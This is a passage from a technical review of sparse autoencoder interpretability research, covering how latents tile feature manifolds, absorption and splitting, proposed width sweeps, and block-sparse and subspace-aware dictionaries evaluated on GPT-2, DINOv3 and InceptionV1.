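Ising couplings and the much simpler conditional probability separated the three manifolds most clearly, and did about equally well. Cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them. This supports the researchers' view that latents on the same manifold need not point in similar directions, and counts against the older method of grouping latents by direction. But the test used only nine latents and may have been biased against cosine similarity. If the researchers chose the latents as they did for restricted $R^2$, they removed each chosen direction before choosing the next, which favours latents that point in different directions.

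They then applied the full procedure to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew about. It also found a manifold they hadn't looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. This is the best argument for the method, because no one has to guess the concept in advance. But their steering tests covered only temperature, age, year, colour and weekday, so the tests don't show whether Llama uses the uncertainty manifold.

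The procedure will probably miss fine tiling. Suppose a manifold is active on 1% of tokens and an SAE divides it into 100 equal patches. Two unrelated latents that each fire as rarely as one of these tiles would fire together by chance only about five times in 500 million tokens. With 1,000 patches, they would fire together about once in 10 billion tokens. If two latents this rare never fire together, that is hardly evidence that they are mutually exclusive.

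Step 4 could also reject a cleanly shattered manifold. If exactly one of 24 latents fires at each point, the activations vary equally in 23 directions, even when the decoded points all lie in a plane. Running the check on the decoded points would avoid this. Bhalla and colleagues place real SAEs in the dilution regime, where they expect the couplings to form no clear communities, and they describe the procedure as a workaround.

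### Other reasons for latents to multiply

Many related latents can come from a discrete hierarchy as well as from tiling. Dorrell considers a latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", which fires only when "dog" does. With an L1 penalty, this pair is never optimal unless the two directions are identical. Training can resolve this by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed. This ordinary splitting should end once every breed the network represents has a latent.

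Absorption removes the conflict differently. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". Instead, the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, so that the general latent does not fire on that word. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents falls from two to one. The reconstruction is the same, but the "starts with S" latent now misses "short" for no apparent reason. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "everything else".

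To check whether trained SAEs avoid such nested pairs, Dorrell tested 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE on text like its training data. None of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the optimality condition that rules out nesting. Some pairs did violate it on French or German text and on computer code. Researchers looking for nested latents should therefore use text similar to the training data, because on other text the SAE may seem to contain hierarchies that its training had removed.

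Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for the first letters of words in GPT-2. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on activation vectors to find the letter's direction, then selected the latents that best predicted the letter. They counted a case as full absorption when all of these latents were inactive on a word but another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The table gives their averages for TopK SAEs.

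| Latents | k = 60 | k = 120 | k = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% |

Absorption rises steadily with dictionary width only at the tightest budget. At the looser budgets, it is highest in the mid-sized dictionary. It affects roughly one in nine to one in four words, which is common enough to distort any count of latents.

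The same researchers applied absorption scores to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours, countries and animals. For TopK at $k = 120$, the average contribution of absorbing latents was about 50% at all three widths. This score doesn't distinguish absorption from tiling. If an SAE tiles the ring of months, the latent for one part of the year supplies the "month" direction while the latents chosen to represent months in general don't activate. The benchmark counts this as absorption.

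Dead latents also add to the count. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, trained SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions. The largest had a much higher share of dead latents and split concepts excessively, while the middle size gave the best balance. A signed quantity can also take up two latents with opposite directions, which will not be connected by a search for near-duplicates or a cosine threshold for similar latents.

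| Cause | When the latents fire | Their directions | As width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling | neighbours overlap, distant ones never fire together | change gradually along the manifold | latents keep increasing |
| Splitting of a discrete group | one at a time, in no particular order | no gradual progression | stops at the number of members |
| Absorption | the general latent is silent when a specific one fires | the specific latent includes the general direction | depends on the budget |
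| Duplicates | on the same inputs | almost identical | copies add nothing new |
| Dead latents | never | can be anything | their share often rises |

Once the researcher has the activations, only the first two causes are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, the researcher needs inputs between the known values, such as 61.5 degrees when the known values are 61 and 62, to see whether activity passes smoothly from one latent to the next. This test works only if the network represents the in-between values, which it apparently does not do for weekdays.

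### Counting latents on one manifold as the dictionary grows

The direct test is a width sweep. A researcher picks a manifold whose values are known, trains SAEs with a wide range of widths on the same activations, and counts how many of each SAE's latents lie on that manifold.

The allocation model predicts how the count $n$ should grow. In the best dictionary, the next latent on the manifold gains as much as the next newly found feature would. The first gain is proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the benign regime, the number of features found is proportional to $N$, so the second gain is proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Setting them equal gives

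$$n \propto N^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

In the pathological regime, the count for the most common manifold grows in proportion to $N$. If the SAE uses fixed axes, the count stays near $2d_i$. The following predictions are original calculations. They use $\alpha = 0.1$, in line with the lower estimates for language models, and the geometric rule that $\beta$ is 2 divided by the intrinsic dimension.

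| | Slope on logarithmic axes | Growth when width rises 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed axes | 0 | none |
| Benign tiling, one intrinsic dimension | 0.37 | 4.6 times |
| Benign tiling, two intrinsic dimensions | 0.55 | 10 times |
| Pathological tiling | 1 | 64 times |

The sweep could also test the geometric rule without an estimate of $\alpha$. In the benign regime, $\alpha$ scales every manifold's slope by the same factor, so it cancels from the ratio of any two slopes. If the rule holds, the slope for a one-dimensional manifold should be two thirds of the slope for a two-dimensional one.

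The counting rule has to be comparable across dictionary widths. A fixed firing cutoff would miss small tiles, as support size does. The 90% rule that Dalili and Mahdavi used on their synthetic features works for tiles of any size. But unrelated latents overlap slightly with any subspace, and a wider dictionary has more of them. Repeating the count in random subspaces of equal dimension would show how much of the increase in the count with width comes from chance overlap.

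Sparsity needs to be controlled as carefully as width. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved the sparsity budget at a fixed width, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from 32 to 647, so a small change in the budget during the sweep could look like the effect of a larger dictionary. With an L1 penalty, the number of active latents can change with width unless $\lambda$ is adjusted to keep it constant. Running the sweep once with $\lambda$ fixed and once with the number of active latents fixed would show whether the result depends on this choice. Each width also needs several random seeds and enough training for its latents to settle, which will take more tokens in the wider SAEs.

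Some features should serve as controls. A single direction should keep its one or two latents, and weekdays should need about seven if they are separate clusters. The parity puzzles in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* are another control, because that task contains no manifolds.

As a positive control, a researcher could add points from an artificial manifold, such as a sphere, to real activation vectors, choosing how often the points appear and how much their intensity varies. L1 SAEs should tile the sphere if the intensity is fixed, and stop adding latents near $2d_i$ if it varies widely. If counting latents failed to detect tiling in the fixed-intensity case, a flat count for a natural manifold would be weak evidence against tiling.

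Even a rising count wouldn't prove that tiling keeps rare features from getting latents. A circle could take 9,000 latents in a dictionary of 100 million and leave nearly all the rest for other features. The sweep should therefore also record the width at which each of a set of known rare features gets a latent.

A search of the literature turned up no full sweep of this kind, though several studies did parts of one. Michaud and colleagues varied width over a large range, but on synthetic manifolds with no other features competing for latents. Bhalla and colleagues studied known manifolds in Llama, but at only two widths. Dalili and Mahdavi counted latents on known features, but in dictionaries of only one width.

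The closest result on a real manifold comes from the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues report that these latents recur in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width. Such splits combine the count with a second quantity rather than dividing the count into finer ranges, which favours a roughly fixed number of tiles over steady growth. But this curve has one intrinsic dimension, so growth would be modest even under the allocation model. A manifold with six or more intrinsic dimensions would be a more demanding test, though researchers have not yet identified one in a language model.

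## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Width sweeps test for tiling in ordinary SAEs. Another test is to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose units are subspaces, which several teams built in 2026. If the network represents a feature in several dimensions, one large enough subspace can hold the whole feature, so the dictionary is less likely to tile it. If subspaces describe the same activation vectors more compactly than single directions do, SAEs may have been using latents for fragments of larger features.

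### How block sparsity works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their dictionaries block-sparse featurizers. Before training, they divide the latents into $G$ blocks of $b$ latents each. The basic design then processes an activation vector in four steps:

1. A linear encoder computes an activation for every latent, which may be negative.
2. Each block gets a score $\|z_g\|$, the length of the vector formed by its $b$ activations.
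3. The $k$ blocks with the highest scores stay active, and the rest drop to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions of the active blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{active}} D_g\, z_g$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the directions of the block's latents. A block incurs no penalty for using all of them, because its score depends only on the total length. When a block is active, the length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which value the feature has. With $b = 1$, the method becomes a TopK SAE whose latents can take either sign.

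Setting the penalty to $\lambda$ times the length of each block's activations removes the L1 penalty's incentive to tile a circle. On a circle of radius 1, that length is the same at every angle, so a diagonal point is penalized no more than a point on an axis. An original calculation gives one block of two latents a loss of 0.0975 at $\lambda = 0.1$, the lower limit that an L1 SAE approaches only as its number of latents grows without bound.

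Fel and colleagues tried three variants:

| Variant | Encoder and decoder | How it chooses blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | learned separately | keeps the $k$ longest |
| Grassmannian | the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, which are perpendicular within a block | keeps the $k$ longest |
| Group lasso | learned separately | shortens every block by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero |

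Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity from a statistical model. Suppose that each feature is usually off, that when it is on its values are spread evenly over a ball in its own $b$-dimensional subspace, and that the activation vector contains some random noise. The most probable explanation of a vector then minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. The penalty rises with $b$ if the ball is large enough, so a bigger block has to reduce the error more to be included. The derivation shows that block sparsity suits features of this kind, but not that networks have them, and they present the model as a hypothesis.

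### Recovering known shapes

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues put 128 synthetic features into 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, helices and tori, and each input was the sum of four features. The features need about 237 dimensions in total, so this test involves superposition. They matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted it and measured how much of the feature's variance that block explained. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature has dimensions.

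Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with the Grassmannian variant and got a smaller advantage. The variant's average score was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. When they regrouped the SAE's latents after training, based on which ones fire together, the SAE reached 0.65. Much of the geometry was therefore present in the SAE but spread over separate latents, as Bhalla and colleagues argue. Regrouping worked less well when features tended to occur together. Its best score was then 0.59, while the block dictionary stayed at 0.77.

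Other researchers have proposed different multidimensional units. A mixture of factor analysers covers activation space with local regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and treats every vector as coming from one region. It scored only 0.38 in Fel and colleagues' test because it chooses among regions instead of adding features. SMixAE, which routes inputs to small groups of latents, scored 0.71. Both scored between 0.85 and 0.88 after the researchers changed them to select and add blocks. Bilinear autoencoders use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation vector.

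### Description length

Larger blocks always reduce reconstruction error in real networks, so error alone can't show which unit is better. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries on three models that predict road scenes. On the smaller dataset, an SAE with 64 active latents explained 59% of the variance, and the paper's block dictionary with 64 active blocks explained 67%. But each block had four latents, so the block dictionary used 256 numbers per input instead of 64.

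Fel and colleagues tried to account for this by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{L(D)}{T}$$

The first part identifies the active blocks, the second gives their activations, and the third corrects the remaining error $r$. The last is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, divided among the $T$ vectors that it helps to transmit. Blocks save the most bits on the first part. Picking 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three latents, an SAE that picks the same 48 latents individually out of 24,576 needs about 497 bits (an original calculation). Larger blocks also leave less error to correct, but they have more activations to transmit.

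Fel and colleagues used activation vectors from the last layer of DINOv3, an image model from Meta. To choose a target accuracy, they made the vectors coarser until performance on image tasks fell. The vectors could lose about 20% of their variance before classification and segmentation got worse, but only about 10% before depth estimation did. Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and block dimensions from 1 to 32.

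At the 20% level, the Grassmannian variant had its shortest descriptions with two to four dimensions per block, at every width and sparsity tested. The vanilla variant did best with one to three, so single directions were best in some settings. Fel and colleagues say the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

The result is weaker evidence of tiling than it first appears. The dictionaries in each comparison have the same number of blocks, so one with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many latents as the SAE. The bit count accounts for those extra latents, but the SAE is never given the same number. The count also treats every combination of active latents as equally likely. If two latents usually fire together, a more efficient code could transmit them in fewer bits, which would help the SAE.

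An SAE's description would be longer than the block dictionary's even if the SAE didn't tile. If it represented every circle with a fixed pair of axes, its description would still need to specify two latents where the block dictionary's specifies one block. The block dictionary's shorter description therefore suggests that groups of latents belong together, but it doesn't show whether they serve as axes or as tiles.

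### How many dimensions features use

A block may use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 if a block's activations lie along one direction and $b$ if they spread evenly over all $b$ dimensions. In DINOv3 the average settled near 3, even for blocks of 16 latents. In the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say the average covers about 32,000 concepts and suggest that two to four dimensions are natural for pictures of a three-dimensional world. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a higher average of about 5.3 for 16-latent blocks in a model that controls robots.

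These figures depend heavily on the measure. Stable rank mostly reflects a block's strongest direction. Fel and colleagues also computed an effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight. For the vanilla and Grassmannian variants at $b = 16$, it was 60 to 66% of the block dimension, or about ten dimensions.

Blocks can also appear to have more dimensions than the features they represent. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, blocks of ten latents that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1. A penalty on unneeded dimensions lowered this only to 4.2. The average for eight-dimensional features was much more accurate, 8.1 without the penalty and 7.9 with it. An average of three dimensions in DINOv3 therefore doesn't establish that a typical feature has three.

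If the lower figures are right, pathological scaling is less likely in general but still possible for image models. Estimates of $\alpha$ for images put the limit anywhere from 1.5 to 10 intrinsic dimensions, and features with two to four dimensions fall within that range.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The clearest case of tiling is curve detection in InceptionV1. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Liv Gorton later found SAE latents for angles that the neurons didn't cover. Together, the neurons and latents divide the full circle of orientations into narrow ranges.

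Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16-latent blocks and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. When they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into components that repeat a whole number of times per rotation. The component that repeats once carried 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice 18%, and the one that repeats three times 12%. To check that the analysis hadn't created the extra components, they passed an artificial signal with only the first component and random noise through the same block. The second and third components then each carried 0.04% of the variance.

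The second component has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart, which explains why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to both. Each component needs its own plane, so the first three take up six dimensions, although a single angle specifies the orientation. This is the kind of ripple Olah predicted, and it favors local latents in an SAE more than a flat circle would.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are an artifact of the method. That seems too strong, because InceptionV1's own neurons also respond to narrow ranges of angles. The block describes the whole set of neurons more simply, but the local orientation detectors are also real parts of the network.

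### A subspace-aware SAE for language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that plain block sparsity is a poor fit for language. Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless trained a similar design, the subspace-aware SAE, on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also keeps the blocks with the longest activations, but adds a penalty on the number of dimensions each block uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*$$

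$E_g$ is the block's encoder, so $D_g E_g$ maps an activation vector to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of this map's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each independent direction. If a direction contributes little, the penalty pushes its singular value towards zero.

Splitting a feature between blocks raises this loss. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a single feature that covers a sphere of radius $t$ evenly, with one active block per input. If the blocks are large enough and $\lambda$ is below $t^2/d_i$, every optimal solution assigns almost all inputs to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. Even a part of the sphere varies in all $d_i$ directions, so each block that takes a part incurs the penalty for all of them. For a circle with $\lambda = 0.1$, an original calculation gives a loss of 0.19 with one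 block and at least 0.33 with two blocks that each take a pair of opposite quarters.

The proof depends on the penalty, because without it two blocks that both span the circle's plane do as well as one. The proof also doesn't cover superposition, where the encoder has to pick several correct blocks at once, and it doesn't show that training reaches the best solution.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared the subspace-aware SAE with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2. They trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens, with 24,576 latents and about 120 active per token. The subspace-aware SAE's latents were grouped into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token.

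| | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the family member (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Cross-entropy score (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstructed vectors, with 100% meaning it predicts as well as it does from the originals. The subspace-aware SAE loses 1.3 points, roughly three to four times as much as the ordinary SAEs. The interpretability score measures how well a short written description predicts when a unit fires. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fully cover a block that holds several related values.

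The subspace-aware SAE's advantage in first-letter absorption depends on the metric. Across three widths and three sparsity budgets, it had the lowest full absorption in eight of nine settings, but the lowest average absorption in only four. The training setups also differed, since only the subspace-aware SAE used normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup.

To test member prediction, the researchers selected units that detect a family, such as weekdays, then trained a classifier to tell from their activations which member was present. They allowed either one block or up to six ordinary latents, and each unit had to fire on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that fires only on "Monday" would normally fail that requirement, so this isn't a direct test of tiling: it excluded the latents that would identify members in a tiled SAE. The low score shows that the SAE's general weekday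 latents don't carry much information about the day, but other latents might. With up to 24 latents, the gap shrank from 17 points to 8.

### When blocks split or merge features

Block dictionaries can also split a single feature across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries on the same synthetic data, and some curved features needed two blocks in one run but only one in another. Every feature fit into a single block in at least one run, so none was too complex for one block. Reducing the dictionary to one block per feature didn't prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks when only four features were present caused every feature to split.

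The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of the feature, not separate regions of it. This differs from tiling, but it still uses extra blocks on features the dictionary has already found. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by making the selection rule skip any block that overlaps too much with a stronger one. The share of shapes recovered well rose from 77% to 90%. They tested only the Grassmannian variant, which has no penalty like Dalili and Mahdavi's.

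Blocks can also merge unrelated features, because using a second dimension of an active block incurs no extra penalty. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, some three-dimensional blocks each represented up to three separate line segments. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a possible real example, a block for the two sides of a robot's gripper. Its activations form an X, and a separate SAE latent covers each side. Engels and colleagues define two parts that are never active together as separate features, so the two latents may describe the gripper better than the block does. The GPT-2 block that responds to days, months, years and seasons may also merge separate features, since Engels and colleagues found separate rings for days, months and years.

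Researchers therefore have to choose the block size, and blocks that are too large or too small both cause problems. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of training a dictionary with mixed block sizes, but none worked. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early on and stayed there. Tao and colleagues did train a version in which each block has four latents and can use one, two or four of them on a given input, but its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of their fixed-size version.

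### Whether blocks would free latents for rare features

A search of the literature turned up no study of how many rare features a block dictionary finds as it grows. The closest data are absorption scores for concept families at three widths, from Dalili and Mahdavi:

| Latents | Subspace-aware, 60 active | TopK, 60 active | Subspace-aware, 240 active | TopK, 240 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 5.5% | 43.4% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
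| 24,576 | 5.5% | 49.2% | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| 49,152 | 13.7% | 38.7% | 58.1% | 58.6% |

The subspace-aware SAE showed more absorption in its widest dictionary than in its narrowest, and its advantage over TopK was gone at 240 active latents. This suggests that wide block dictionaries also start to spread one family over several blocks. But the families are mostly sets of separate items, such as countries and animals, so the absorption scores provide little evidence about continuous features.

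Even if blocks never split a feature, they wouldn't always find more features than single latents do. The next table, an original calculation, uses the allocation model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and one million latents. It assumes that every feature is the same kind and fits in one block of five latents, and that blocks never merge features.

| Every feature is | Found by an ordinary SAE | Found with blocks of five |
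|---|---|---|
| a single direction | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| a tiled curve (β = 2) | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| a tiled surface (β = 1) | 260,000 | 200,000 |
| a tiled shape with four intrinsic dimensions (β = 0.5) | 84,000 | 200,000 |
| five-dimensional, with two latents per axis | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Large blocks help most when features have many dimensions. For single directions and simple curves, most of their latents go unused, and the ordinary SAE finds more features even though it tiles the curves. Blocks of two would do better on flat circles, but they are too small to represent a helix of years or the six-dimensional loop of curve orientations.
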